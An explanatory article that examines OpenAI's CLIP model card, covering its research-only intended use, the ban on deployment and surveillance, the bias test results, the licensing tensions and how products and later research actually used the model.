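# OpenAI's CLIP model card: intended research use, out-of-scope uses and data limits

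## What CLIP is, and what its model card says about who should use it

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well text matches an image. OpenAI released it on 5 January 2021, the same day it presented DALL·E, a model that generates images from written descriptions. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s newest AI models draw and recognize objects more efficiently* (2021) covered both the next day.

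OpenAI's code repository for CLIP includes a model card, a short document that sets out what a model is for, who should use it, what data it was trained on and how it performed in tests. OpenAI names AI researchers as the main intended users. It lists deployed use (roughly, running the model in a working product or service), surveillance and facial recognition as out of scope. The card also describes the training dataset, which OpenAI kept private. The card's guidance on use does not have the force of a licence.

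### How CLIP matches pictures with texts

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), usually called the CLIP paper, describes a model built from two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both vectors to length one, multiplies them position by position and adds the products. The sum is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, called their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

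OpenAI trained the two encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, in batches of 32,768 pairs. Comparing every image in a batch with every text gives a grid of about 1.07 billion similarities, and only the 32,768 on the diagonal belong to real pairs. Training raises those and lowers all the others. For image i, the model converts its row of the grid into probabilities:

p(text j | image i) = exp(s · cos(image i, text j)) / Σₖ exp(s · cos(image i, text k))

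The penalty for that image is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true text. The same calculation down the columns gives a penalty for each text, based on the probability of its true image, and the loss is the average of the image and text results. The scale factor s is also learned, and OpenAI capped it at 100 to keep training stable.

OpenAI first tried a network that predicts an image's caption word by word. It learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, three times more slowly than a simple baseline that predicts the caption's words in no particular order. Training that baseline to match images with captions, instead of predicting the words, made it another four times more efficient. Because CLIP uses this matching approach, it can only rank texts it is given and cannot write its own description of a picture.

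### Zero-shot classification and linear probes

Zero-shot classification here means using that ranking to sort images into categories without any training examples of those categories. The user writes a list of labels (the class taxonomy) and puts each one into a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP computes the cosine similarity between the image and each phrase and multiplies it by 100. The softmax formula above then turns the results into percentages that add up to 100.

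OpenAI's *CLIP* code repository has a worked example that compares one image with the 100 category names of CIFAR-100, a research dataset. The top five results are snake at 65.31%, turtle at 12.29%, sweet pepper at 3.83%, lizard at 1.88% and crocodile at 1.75%. These percentages make small differences in similarity look large. Snake's percentage is 5.3 times turtle's, but the natural logarithm of 5.3 is about 1.67, so the two cosines differ by only 0.017. The percentages are also shares among the labels supplied, so some label always ranks first, even if none fits the image. If the user deleted "snake" from the list, turtle would rise from 12% to 35%.

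CLIP's accuracy also depends on how the labels are worded. ImageNet has one class for construction cranes and another for the birds, and the word "crane" alone does not distinguish them. Radford and colleagues raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points by writing "A photo of a" before each label, and by a further 3.5 by averaging over 80 different phrasings. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement of CLIP that good results sometimes take trial and error with the wording.

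A linear probe uses only CLIP's image encoder. The researcher runs a set of labelled pictures through the encoder and trains a simple classifier (logistic regression) to predict each picture's label from the resulting vector. The zero-shot method also uses a linear classifier, but the text encoder produces its weights from the label names. On most of the datasets in the CLIP paper, the zero-shot classifier scores 10 to 25 points below a fully trained probe.

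Results on ImageNet show why researchers might still care about zero-shot classification, the weaker method. The best CLIP model scored 76.2% there zero-shot and 85.4% with a probe. But on seven other collections that show similar objects in different conditions, such as sketches or odd camera angles, the probe's average accuracy was slightly lower than the zero-shot classifier's. OpenAI compared the probe to a student who has revised only from past exam papers. Radford and colleagues were more cautious and said they could not confidently explain the result. This question about robustness, meaning how well a model performs on images unlike those it was fitted to, is close to the main purpose the model card gives for CLIP.

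### The model card format

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format that OpenAI followed. Mitchell and colleagues objected that people discovered biases in commercial systems, such as face analysis that failed more often on darker-skinned women, only after companies had deployed them. What documentation existed gave little information about which people a model worked well for. They asked developers to publish a record of one or two pages with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

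The intended-use section has three entries: primary intended uses, primary intended users and out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the last on warning labels for food and toys. Their examples are technical limits that lead to bad output if ignored. One text model is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one), and one image classifier is for black-and-white pictures only, with a pointer to a related model for colour.

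Their two sample cards go a little further. The card for a smile detector warns against using it to read emotions, but this limit still comes from the data, because the people who labelled the photographs judged expressions and not feelings. The card for a toxic comment detector excludes fully automated moderation and judgments about specific individuals. This limit concerns how people should use a score, and a more accurate score would not obviously remove it.

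OpenAI relied much more heavily on ethical limits. Its restriction of CLIP to English is an ordinary technical limit, since it had not tested other languages. Its objection to deployment is both technical and ethical, because its concern is that untested use could do harm. The exclusion of surveillance and facial recognition applies "regardless of performance", so no test result could lift it. The model card format allows for such exclusions. In its section on ethical considerations, developers are asked to name uses that are "especially fraught", and the answer may affect intended use. OpenAI did not follow the format's suggestion to point users to a more suitable model.

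### The card, its copies and its dates

The original card is the file model-card.md in OpenAI's repository. According to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the repository was created on 16 December 2020 and last changed in July 2024. Many users instead find the card on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. That version, OpenAI's *Model Card*, opens with a disclaimer that its text is "taken and modified" from the official repository.

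The disclaimer does not list the modifications. Some are easy to spot, such as the sample code for Hugging Face's own software library and the model type entry, which covers the particular image encoder offered on that page. The copy does not indicate whether the sentences about use were altered, so quotations from it may differ from OpenAI's wording. The exact wording and the history of edits are in OpenAI's own file.

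Hugging Face's documentation page *CLIP* mistakenly gives the date on the CLIP paper, 26 February 2021, as the model's release date. The model came out seven weeks earlier. The paper was probably public before that February date too, because *Tell Me a Picture*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described it as already out while DALL·E's paper was still to come. OpenAI released the weights, the learned numbers the code needs to work, over fifteen months. In the table, ResNet (RN) and vision transformer (ViT) are two designs of image encoder, and the parameter counts include the text encoder.

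| Release | Models | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | RN50, ViT-B/32 | 102, 151 |
| March 2021 | RN101, RN50x4 | 120, 178 |
| July 2021 | RN50x16, ViT-B/16 | 291, 150 |
| January 2022 | RN50x64, ViT-L/14 | 623, 428 |
| April 2022 | ViT-L/14@336px | 428 |

Radford and colleagues used the model in the bottom row for their results unless they said otherwise. So a researcher who downloaded CLIP in 2021 and followed the model card's references to the paper was mostly reading test results for a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released.

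The Hugging Face copies do little to clarify this. OpenAI's *Model Card* for ViT-L/14, a model whose weights came out in January 2022, still gives the model date as January 2021, and it differs from the copy for the smaller ViT-B/32 only in the model type and the code. Neither copy lists versions. For the 336-pixel model, a Hugging Face contributor proposed a card that reuses the intended-use text. Mitchell and colleagues had wanted a new card with each release because a model's performance can change between versions. In their toxicity example, version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 performed much more evenly.

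### What the card contains

The card begins by explaining that OpenAI developed CLIP to learn what makes computer vision robust and to test whether a model can generalize to arbitrary classification tasks zero-shot. CLIP "was not developed for general model deployment", according to the card. The card then gives the date and model type, lists intended and out-of-scope uses, and describes the training data and why OpenAI gathered it. The performance section names 33 datasets but leaves the scores to the paper. OpenAI acknowledges that CLIP struggles with counting objects and with fine distinctions between similar classes. The card ends with a section on bias and a link to a feedback form.

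In the model card's bias section, OpenAI reports results from testing CLIP on FairFace, a dataset of face images labelled by race, gender and age. Accuracy was above 96% on gender for every racial group, about 93% on race and about 63% on age. These figures match the linear-probe results in the CLIP paper. The card doesn't include this detail, but it should, because zero-shot CLIP did worse on race and age. For faces that FairFace labels White, Radford and colleagues report 58.3% accuracy on race for zero-shot CLIP, against 93.4% for the probe.

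Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI mentions that it often used linear probes, but only to warn that they can underestimate a model's performance. That is fair if the alternative is retraining the whole network, which usually does better. But linear probes can overestimate how well CLIP will work for someone who types in labels. The omission is awkward because the card invites researchers to explore this use, known as zero-shot classification.

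### Who counts as an intended user

OpenAI describes CLIP as "a research output for research communities". It hopes that researchers will use the model to understand zero-shot classification, and that others will use it for "interdisciplinary studies of the potential impact of such models". It gives the paper's chapter on broader impacts as an example of such a study. OpenAI says the primary intended users are AI researchers, and imagines them studying robustness, generalization, and other capabilities, biases and constraints of vision models.

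CLIP is the subject of study in all of these uses. A sociologist who examines how CLIP labels photographs of politicians fits the interdisciplinary clause reasonably well. It is less clear whether the clause covers using CLIP to sort 50,000 photographs for a project about politicians, because CLIP is then a research tool rather than the subject. OpenAI's use of the word "primary" implies that there are secondary users, but it names none.

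A hospital research team runs into the same difficulty. If it tests whether CLIP works on tissue images from an unfamiliar microscope, it is doing robustness research, regardless of which department funds it. If it uses CLIP to pick out tumour slides for a study of cancer, the intended-use entry doesn't make clear whether that counts. The closest guidance is under out-of-scope uses, where OpenAI advises against even non-deployed uses, such as image search in a constrained setting, without thorough testing on a fixed set of labels. Test results support that caution. On a dataset of lymph-node tissue, zero-shot CLIP scored 19.5 points below a linear probe on an older network, although Radford and colleagues doubted that a zero-shot test is meaningful for a task that CLIP, like most people, may never have encountered. The Hugging Face page for PLIP, a CLIP-style model for pathology, repeats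 OpenAI's intended-use text almost unchanged, so it doesn't settle the question either.

An artist who uses CLIP's scores to steer an image generator is further from the card's intended use. The artist is not a researcher in the card's sense and is not classifying anything, and the card does not mention making images. Some of this work surely did explore what CLIP has learned, but counting it as research on that basis would greatly stretch the card's term "research communities".

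The CLIP paper is noticeably less strict than the model card, which presents such models as something to study before anyone relies on them. Radford and colleagues see "significant promise" in CLIP for image search, and they expect its adaptability could open up applications "that are hard for us to envision today". Many people who downloaded CLIP will have read the paper before the card.

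## Why the card ruled out deployed use, and what users did

OpenAI states that "any deployed use case" of CLIP, "whether commercial or not", is "currently out of scope". For non-deployed uses, such as constrained image search, it asks only for thorough testing first, on images from the intended setting and with a fixed list of labels. It also warns that "untested and unconstrained" deployment could do harm.

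The card rules out all deployed uses, but its warning of potential harm covers only untested and unconstrained deployment. If a museum spent a year testing CLIP on its own photographs with forty fixed labels, it would meet OpenAI's condition for image search, and its system would be neither untested nor unconstrained. But once visitors could use the system, it would count as deployed and be out of scope, however good the test results were.

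### Does the reason support the ban?

OpenAI ruled out deployed use because its safety assessment showed "a high need for task specific testing", especially given that CLIP's performance varies with the labels. This is a good reason to test before deploying, but it does not explain why someone who has tested the model and got good results should still not deploy it. OpenAI seems to accept that deployment may follow testing, because at the top of the card it tells researchers who want to deploy such a model to find out first how it behaves in the setting they have in mind.

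The best defence of the ban is that in January 2021 there were no agreed standards for testing such a model. A rule requiring tests before deployment is only useful if developers can tell whether a model has passed. Radford and colleagues described their own bias tests as limited in scope and asked the research community to develop more robust ones. They also asked what "sufficiently" safe behaviour would look like in a deployed system, but did not answer the question. If OpenAI could not say how much testing was enough, a temporary ban was safer than letting each developer decide.

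This defence works best for products where customers type their own labels, because the developer cannot test labels it has not foreseen. It is weaker for the museum, which can test all forty of its labels. OpenAI also mentions the lack of testing norms only to explain why it excludes surveillance and facial recognition, not to explain the general ban. If missing norms were the reason for that ban, OpenAI should have given some idea in the card of what would end it, but it did not. The Hugging Face copy still had the word "currently" in July 2026, five and a half years after the release.

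### How much the labels matter

An example with invented numbers shows why OpenAI worried about the choice of labels. Suppose CLIP compares a photograph of a girl with the labels "thief" and "woman", and the cosine similarities are 0.24 and 0.23. CLIP multiplies these by 100 to get 24 and 23, and the softmax turns the gap of 1 into a ratio of e, about 2.7, so "thief" gets 73% and "woman" 27%. If a developer then adds the label "child", with a similarity of 0.26, its share is e³ / (e³ + e¹ + e⁰), or 20.1 / 23.8, which is 84%. "Thief" drops to 11% and "woman" to 4%, although the photograph and the model have not changed.

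Radford and colleagues found a similar effect with real photographs. They had zero-shot CLIP classify 10,000 face images from FairFace using 21 labels. Fourteen labels combined a race with a gender, four were non-human ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person"). CLIP gave 4.9% of the images a non-human label. The rate was about 14% for faces that FairFace labels Black and under 8% for every other group. CLIP gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of the images of men and 9.8% of the images of women.

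| FairFace group | Non-human label (%) | Crime-related label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| White | 5.5 | 24.9 |
| Indian | 7.6 | 24.4 |
| Latino | 3.7 | 10.8 |
| Middle Eastern | 2.0 | 19.7 |
| Southeast Asian | 1.9 | 4.4 |
| East Asian | 0.0 | 1.3 |

CLIP gave crime-related labels most often to White and Indian faces. A developer who checked only for those labels would have missed how much more often it gave animal labels to Black faces than to other faces.

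People under 20 had the highest rates of both errors, so Radford and colleagues added the label "child" and ran the test again. The combined error rate fell from 35.0% to 4.3% for ages 3 to 9. It halved for ages 10 to 19, from 29.5% to 14.7%, but barely changed for people in their twenties, from 16.3% to 15.0%. The fourteen descriptions of men and women probably fit young children poorly, and "child" gave the model a better option. Radford and colleagues published this comparison only by age, so it doesn't show whether the new label narrowed the gap between Black faces and others.

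Developers of an app that tags photographs also have to choose a cut-off, the probability below which the app hides a label, and this choice can change which labels appear. Radford and colleagues tried two cut-offs on pictures of members of the US Congress. At 4%, the most probable labels for both men and women included "lawmaker" and "legislator". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" started to appear for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

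Test results also do not carry over safely from one CLIP model to another. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 CLIP-style models that other researchers had trained on public data from LAION, a non-profit that publishes image-text datasets. Some were trained on 400 million image-text pairs and others on about 2 billion. They used the seven animal and crime labels from the CLIP paper and added "human being". Their test images were 597 standardised portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset, in which everyone wears the same grey T-shirt.

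In ViT-L/14, the largest design tested, more training data raised the share of Black men labelled "criminal" from 12% to 77%, and the share of Latino men from 2% to 71%. In the smaller ViT-B/32, the share fell from 99% to 80% for Black men and from 98% to 51% for Latino men.

In their abstract, Birhane and colleagues report that with more data, non-human labels became less likely and "criminal" more likely, but their detailed results are more mixed. Scores for the non-human labels were close to zero at both data sizes, so they could not fall much, and "criminal" became more common only in the larger model design. Birhane and colleagues also warn that different labels, or even a synonym for "human being", could easily reverse the findings. These results support OpenAI's call for task-specific testing, which a developer would need to repeat when upgrading from ViT-B/32 to ViT-L/14.

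### The licence allows what the card rules out

OpenAI published the CLIP repository under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, modification and redistribution. Roboflow, which sells computer-vision tools, tells customers on its *openai clip* page that they can deploy CLIP commercially without any further licence.

The MIT licence covers the code but may not cover the weights. Cubert copied the weights on 4 September 2026 to make *OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14@336px checkpoint (mirror)* (2026). In its notes, the company points out that the weights come from a separate server, through a download function in the MIT-licensed code. OpenAI made no separate licence statement for them, and its own Hugging Face copies carry no licence tag. Cubert therefore marked its copy's licence as "unknown", but still published the copy and offered to take it down if a rights holder objects.

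Others have reached different conclusions. JefferyZhan released a version of the 336-pixel model, *clip-vit-large-path14-336_to_1022*, under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use, and added that users must obey the licence of OpenAI's CLIP. If that is the MIT licence, it permits commercial use. Roboflow's reading seems more natural, since OpenAI built the download into code that it released on MIT terms. An explicit sentence in the card would have settled the matter, but the Hugging Face copy does not mention a licence.

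### What the download figures can show

In July 2026 the Hugging Face copy of ViT-B/32 showed 23,734,261 downloads in a month, or about nine every second. A list on Hugging Face from April 2026 gave 28.8 million for ViT-L/14. Automated systems must account for most of these downloads, because far fewer people are likely to be choosing an image model in any month.

The download figures are a poor measure of how many products contain CLIP. A student's experiment and a company's product each add one download. An automated test that fetches a new copy every night adds thirty a month, and a product that stores the weights can serve millions of people from one download. Cubert designed its software to work roughly this way, saving the weights to a shared cache and then running offline. Hugging Face does not track downloads of Cubert's mirror, and its count for OpenAI's copies excludes anyone who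 gets the weights from OpenAI's own server.

### Products that contain CLIP

Specific products are better evidence of deployment. Immich, a photo library that people run on their own servers, has repackaged OpenAI's model for use in the library as *ViT-B-32__openai*. Immich describes its search as "freeform", meaning that users can type whatever they like, so there is no fixed list of labels. The card calls for such a list even when image search is not deployed.

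OpenAI's stated reason fits search less well than it fits labelling, however. A search takes one text and ranks many images by their similarity to it, so there are no rival labels to change the result. The wording of the query still matters, and some photograph will always rank first, but the software doesn't attach labels to pictures on its own. Birhane and colleagues recall that in 2015 Google's photo app labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". In a search-only library, that word comes up only if somebody types it. The risk is lower but remains, since an innocent search for gorillas could still return a picture of a person.

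The ban on deployment is even harder to apply to Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. According to CompVis' *stable diffusion v1 1*, the first version uses the unmodified text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14, which turns the user's prompt into numbers that guide the drawing. OpenAI's *clip vit large patch14* page, which offers that CLIP model, contains the same ban. Stable Diffusion doesn't use CLIP's image encoder for this step or choose between labels, so the FairFace results are almost no help in predicting how it will behave. The ban still applies if the text encoder alone counts as "the model", but the card doesn't specify whether it does.

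OpenAI also built products on CLIP. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind DALL·E 2. One network, the prior, produces a CLIP image vector from a caption, and another, the decoder, generates a picture from that vector. OpenAI opened DALL·E 2 to a limited group of users in April 2022. By 18 May they had made over 3 million images, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022).

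Strictly speaking, OpenAI did not break its own rule with DALL·E 2, because it used a new CLIP model rather than one it had released. Ramesh and colleagues trained the new model with a larger image encoder, ViT-H/16, and drew half of the training examples from CLIP's original dataset and half from DALL·E's. OpenAI had written in the card that it did not intend CLIP's dataset as the basis for "any commercial or deployed model". For the production version of DALL·E 2, OpenAI used a larger dataset, filtered for aesthetic quality and safety, but it is unclear whether this included CLIP's data.

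The same paper shows why tests need to match the task. If someone sticks a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP can misclassify the image. In one example it gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%. When Ramesh and colleagues fed the vector for that image to their decoder, it still drew apples and never iPods. The vector contained information about the apple that didn't show up in the classification. A developer who had tested only classification would have expected the decoder to fail too.

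DALL·E 3 is a clearer case of deployment. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a filter that checks every image the system produces for nudity and sexual content. The filter combines an unchanged CLIP image encoder with a small model that turns the encoder's output into a safety score. OpenAI does not name the CLIP checkpoint, so it may not be one that the 2021 card covers.

OpenAI's tests show how much work such a filter needs. The first version caught 73.5% of the racy images in a set from early users. It caught one of 64 difficult images, many with only a small offensive area. OpenAI then adjusted the training settings, corrected mislabelled training images and added examples made by pasting a racy picture into a harmless one. It also ran the filter on three crops of each image instead of one. The final version caught 93.9% of the racy images from early users and 50 of the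 64 difficult ones. On another test set, false alarms fell from 22.3% to 10.4%.

This is close to the testing that OpenAI asked for in the 2021 card before non-deployed uses. OpenAI treated such testing as a route to deployment for its own product. That was reasonable, and it is hard to see why a hospital or museum that tested as carefully should have followed a stricter rule.

### How the ban spread to other models

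Developers of later models often copied the ban on deployed use. LAION's card for its ViT-g/14 model introduces it with the words "As per the OpenAI models". The same passage appears in the card for PLIP, the pathology model, and in a copy of a LAION model card that a third party posted on Hugging Face.

The copied text fits poorly with the rest of LAION's card. Just above the ban, LAION lists image retrieval and "image generation guiding and conditioning" among the model's uses. LAION's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-L/14* also carries an MIT licence tag, so it repeats OpenAI's combination of a permissive licence and a ban on deployed use. LAION's models are available through the open-source project OpenCLIP. In a LAION blog post, *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*, Wortsman (2023) cited the use of OpenCLIP in Stable Diffusion's second version as a sign that such models are useful.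 LAION was therefore advertising a successful deployment even though its cards ruled deployment out.

The hosting company DeepInfra leaves out the ban on deployment. It charges $0.0005 a second, or $1.80 an hour, to run OpenAI's 336-pixel model. On its *clip-vit-large-patch14-336* page, DeepInfra describes the training dataset as "unknown" and states that the intended uses and limitations "are not provided". A customer who starts there has no reason to suspect that OpenAI advised against deployment.

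### Would a licence have worked better?

OpenAI could have put its restrictions into a licence. Researchers proposed such licences in 2018, more than two years before CLIP came out. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, counted 41,700 model repositories on Hugging Face with a Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) by January 2024, about a quarter of those they analysed. These licences let people use and modify a model but forbid particular uses. BLOOM's licence, for example, prohibits using the language model to predict whether someone will commit a crime. The first version of Stable Diffusion also has such a licence, which is meant to be binding, but it includes a component from CLIP, whose restrictions are only advice.

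If a user breaks such a licence, the licensor can ask a court to stop the use or award damages. McDuff and colleagues argue that the terms also deter misuse without a lawsuit, because companies have legal teams that check what they have agreed to. They note that model cards have no explicit enforcement mechanism. That matters for CLIP because the people in the photographs bear much of the risk but have no say in whether a developer follows the card's advice.

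A licence can be enforced only if the licensor discovers a violation and is willing to act on it. Most of these licences rely on copyright and contract law, and McDuff and colleagues acknowledge that how copyright applies to AI systems is uncertain. One developer they interviewed said licensing was "not our expertise". McDuff and colleagues also worry that a growing variety of licences will confuse users, and they call for standard clauses.

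If CLIP's licence had prohibited "deployed use", the biggest difficulty would have been the wording, because OpenAI never defined the phrase. A hospital research team, or someone running Immich at home, could have needed a lawyer to find out whether they were allowed to continue. Some researchers would probably have avoided the model altogether, which would have defeated the purpose of releasing it. The vague wording did less damage in the model card because the card had no legal force.

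A blanket ban is still poor advice if careful developers have good reasons to ignore it. OpenAI's evidence supported a more modest instruction to test the exact model, with the exact labels and cut-offs, on the kinds of people and pictures it will be used on. A company could have done that in 2021, starting with the FairFace experiment.

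## Surveillance and facial recognition

OpenAI restricts surveillance and facial recognition more strictly than other uses of CLIP. In the model card, it describes "certain use cases" in these areas as "always out-of-scope regardless of performance of the model". It explains that using AI for such tasks "can be premature currently", given the lack of testing norms and checks to ensure fair use.

### A permanent rule with a temporary reason

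OpenAI's reason for excluding facial recognition, that the use is premature, can't support a permanent rule by itself, because a use that is premature now may be acceptable later. Suppose that by 2030 a standards body has published a good test for facial recognition systems, and a regulator inspects everyone who runs such a system. OpenAI's reason would no longer apply, but the word "always" in the model card would still rule the use out.

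OpenAI may have used "always" to mean only that no level of accuracy justifies an exception while the norms and checks are missing. This reading fits "regardless of performance" and removes the contradiction. But OpenAI calls deployment "currently" out of scope in the preceding paragraph, so readers who then see "always" will probably take it to mean permanently.

The CLIP paper gives a better argument for a permanent rule. A footnote points out that a model can perform well and still be unfit for a use because AI is inappropriate there. The paper also warns that a company might cite high accuracy on underrepresented groups to justify facial recognition, then deploy it in ways that affect some groups disproportionately. Better test scores would not resolve either problem. A permanent ban on all surveillance and facial recognition is arguably too broad, since finding a lost child in a railway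 station is very different from tracking protesters. OpenAI may have included the word "certain" to allow for such differences, but the card gives no examples of which uses are in or out of scope.

### Three uses the card might exclude

A shop manager who types "person in a blue shirt" to search yesterday's camera footage is conducting surveillance by any ordinary definition. Radford and colleagues discuss a similar task, picking out shoplifters in department store images, as one for which AI "may be unfit". The manager could also use the same cameras and software to search for "spilled milk". If the model card's exclusion of surveillance applies to uses, it forbids the first search and perhaps allows the second, but the software can't enforce that distinction.

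Naming a celebrity in a photo is facial recognition in the strict sense, because the software identifies a person from a face. It need not involve surveillance, since a newspaper might do it to caption its archive. The model card probably excludes that use too, but it rules out only "certain" surveillance and facial recognition uses, so archive captioning could fall outside the exclusion.

Estimating someone's age from their face does not identify them, so a checkout camera that judges whether a customer looks old enough to buy beer may fall outside the model card's exclusion of surveillance and facial recognition. If the shop also records the estimated age of everyone who walks past, that looks much more like surveillance.

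The general ban on deployment covers all three systems, so the exclusion matters mainly for research and for uses OpenAI might allow if it lifted that ban. Some research must be acceptable, because OpenAI itself tested CLIP on surveillance footage and celebrity photos in the chapter it recommends in the card as an example.

### OpenAI's tests on camera footage and celebrities

To test CLIP on surveillance images, Radford and colleagues used 515 low-resolution images from 12 video sequences of real outdoor scenes. They wrote captions by hand, and CLIP had to pick the right one from at least six, for example by recognising an empty car park or a school campus. Its accuracy was 91.8%. When they added at least one close wrong answer, such as "parking lot with red car" when the car was white, accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the close wrong answer for 40.7% of the images.

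Those last two figures add up to 91.8%, the original score, so CLIP still recognised the general scene as often as before. But when it had narrowed the choice to the true caption and a near copy, it was right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Its results were also near chance in a separate two-option test of detecting small features, such as a person standing in the corner.

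CLIP's 91.8% accuracy at identifying scenes is less impressive than it sounds, because camera operators already know where each camera points. They want to know which car is there, or whether someone is standing in the corner, and CLIP did badly on those questions. The 515 images also came from only 12 video sequences, so the sample was less varied than its size suggests.

Radford and colleagues tested facial recognition on about 8,000 photos from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, using the celebrities' names as labels. The best model, ViT-L/14, picked the right name 59.2% of the time from 100 names, 43.3% from 1,000 and 42.2% from 2,000. Random guessing would be right 1%, 0.1% and 0.05% of the time. OpenAI had not trained CLIP on a face recognition dataset, so the model had learned these names from the images and captions in its general training data. CelebA contains mostly lighter-skinned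 faces, and Radford and colleagues could not control for race, gender or age, so the results don't show whether CLIP misnamed some groups more often than others.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* concluded that CLIP was weaker than dedicated systems. Google's celebrity recognition was better, and popular surveillance tasks already had large datasets and strong models. But because zero-shot use needs no task-specific training data, CLIP could enable "bespoke, niche surveillance use cases" that no existing model served, and reduce the skill needed to build them. For example, a landlord looking for tenants who keep dogs could type a description instead of collecting and labelling thousands of images. This is a good reason to worry about a model of only moderate accuracy, and it supports the card's exclusion of surveillance uses "regardless of performance"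 better than the lack of testing norms does.

### The card's accuracy figures for faces

The card does not include the surveillance or celebrity results. Its accuracy figures for faces are the FairFace results for gender, race and age, which come from a linear probe. Gender accuracy ranges from 96.5% for faces labelled White to 98.4% for faces labelled Middle Eastern.

The table compares the probe with zero-shot CLIP and with FairFace's own model. "Other" combines the six FairFace groups not labelled White.

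| Accuracy (%) | CLIP, linear probe | CLIP, zero-shot | FairFace's own model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race, White faces | 93.4 | 58.3 | 93.7 |
| Race, other faces | 92.8 | 91.3 | 75.4 |
| Gender, White faces | 96.5 | 95.9 | 94.2 |
| Gender, other faces | 97.7 | 97.2 | 94.4 |
| Age, White faces | 63.8 | 57.1 | 59.7 |
| Age, other faces | 63.1 | 54.3 | 60.7 |

The probe's extra training on FairFace makes little difference to accuracy on gender, although zero-shot accuracy for White faces falls just below the 96% given in the card. It makes far more difference to accuracy on race, but only for faces labelled White. Radford and colleagues warn that the comparison with FairFace's own model is imperfect, because that model sorts race only into White and non-White.

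The age results would be little help in checking whether a customer is old enough to buy beer. FairFace sorts people into nine age bands, from 0–2 to over 70, and even the trained classifier picked the wrong band more than a third of the time. If it correctly picked "10–19", the shop still would not know whether the customer was 18.

OpenAI states in the card that it ran these tests to compare performance across people and find risks, "not to demonstrate an endorsement/enthusiasm for such tasks". That is fair, since finding out whether a model treats groups differently requires testing it on them. But vendors can also use the accuracy figures in their marketing.

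### Researchers adapt CLIP to follow people between cameras

OpenAI concluded that CLIP had little appeal for popular surveillance tasks, but this conclusion assumed the model was used without further training. In *CLIP-ReID*, Li, Sun and Li (2022) retrained it to recognise the same person or vehicle in footage from different cameras, a task called re-identification. They describe their work as the first to use CLIP for this.

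Re-identification datasets label people with numbers, but CLIP needs words. Li and colleagues first froze both of CLIP's encoders and learned four artificial "words" for each person, so that "A photo of a" followed by those words and "person" matched that person's pictures. They then froze these descriptions and retrained the image encoder so that each person's pictures matched the right description more closely than anyone else's.

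On MSMT17, a dataset of 126,441 images of 4,101 people from 15 cameras, the method's top result showed the right person in 88.7% of searches, compared with 85.3% for TransReID, a leading earlier system. Even without the artificial words, a retrained CLIP image encoder reached 84.4%, while a similar model that started from ImageNet training reached 81.8%. CLIP was therefore a better starting point than ImageNet training for a common surveillance task, even though OpenAI's zero-shot tests had made it look unpromising.

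Li and colleagues are AI researchers, the card's intended users, but re-identification is a surveillance task. Their work made CLIP better at following people, whereas OpenAI's own tests measured what it could already do. The card doesn't draw a line between acceptable and excluded research, but this difference would be a sensible basis for one.

Li and colleagues also used DukeMTMC-reID, which contains 36,411 images of 1,404 people. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020) reports that eight cameras on Duke University's campus recorded the footage in 2014, and that researchers used it without the consent of the people filmed. The dataset was taken down in June 2019 after a *Financial Times* report, three years before the CLIP-ReID paper. *Dynamic Template Initialization for Part-Aware Person Re-ID* (2022), published a few months before that paper, avoided the Duke data because of privacy concerns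 and noted that others still used it, including commercially.

*Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) cites research by the MegaPixels project, which found that authors' stated limits on the use of datasets did not restrict use in practice. OpenAI's exclusion of surveillance and facial recognition also relies on goodwill, so it may not restrict use either, and OpenAI can't recall the copies of CLIP that people have already downloaded.

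### How many photos does it take to learn a face?

Radford and colleagues predicted that more powerful models would need fewer photos to connect a face with a name. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) investigated this in *Does CLIP Know My Face?*, using CLIP-type models that the OpenCLIP project had trained on 400 million image-text pairs from LAION. They studied 152 actors rather than private individuals, to protect the latter's privacy. Of the actors, 144 appeared in the data fewer than 300 times each, and eight did not appear at all.

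For each actor, researchers gave the model up to 30 photos and a list of 1,000 names, and repeated the test with 21 phrasings such as "a photo of" followed by the name. If the model's most frequent answer was correct for at least one phrasing, they concluded that the actor was in the training data. The test identified over 69% of the actors who were in the data. It produced no false positives, but only eight of the people tested were not in the data.

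Hintersdorf and colleagues also trained smaller models on a dataset of 2.8 million pairs to control how often each person appeared. The method detected about two in three people who had ten photos in the training data, and about one in four who had a single photo. One photo in 2.8 million is a much larger share than one in OpenAI's 400 million, so the single-photo result may not apply to CLIP. In the LAION data, 25 to 50 photos per person were enough to detect three people in five with the largest model.

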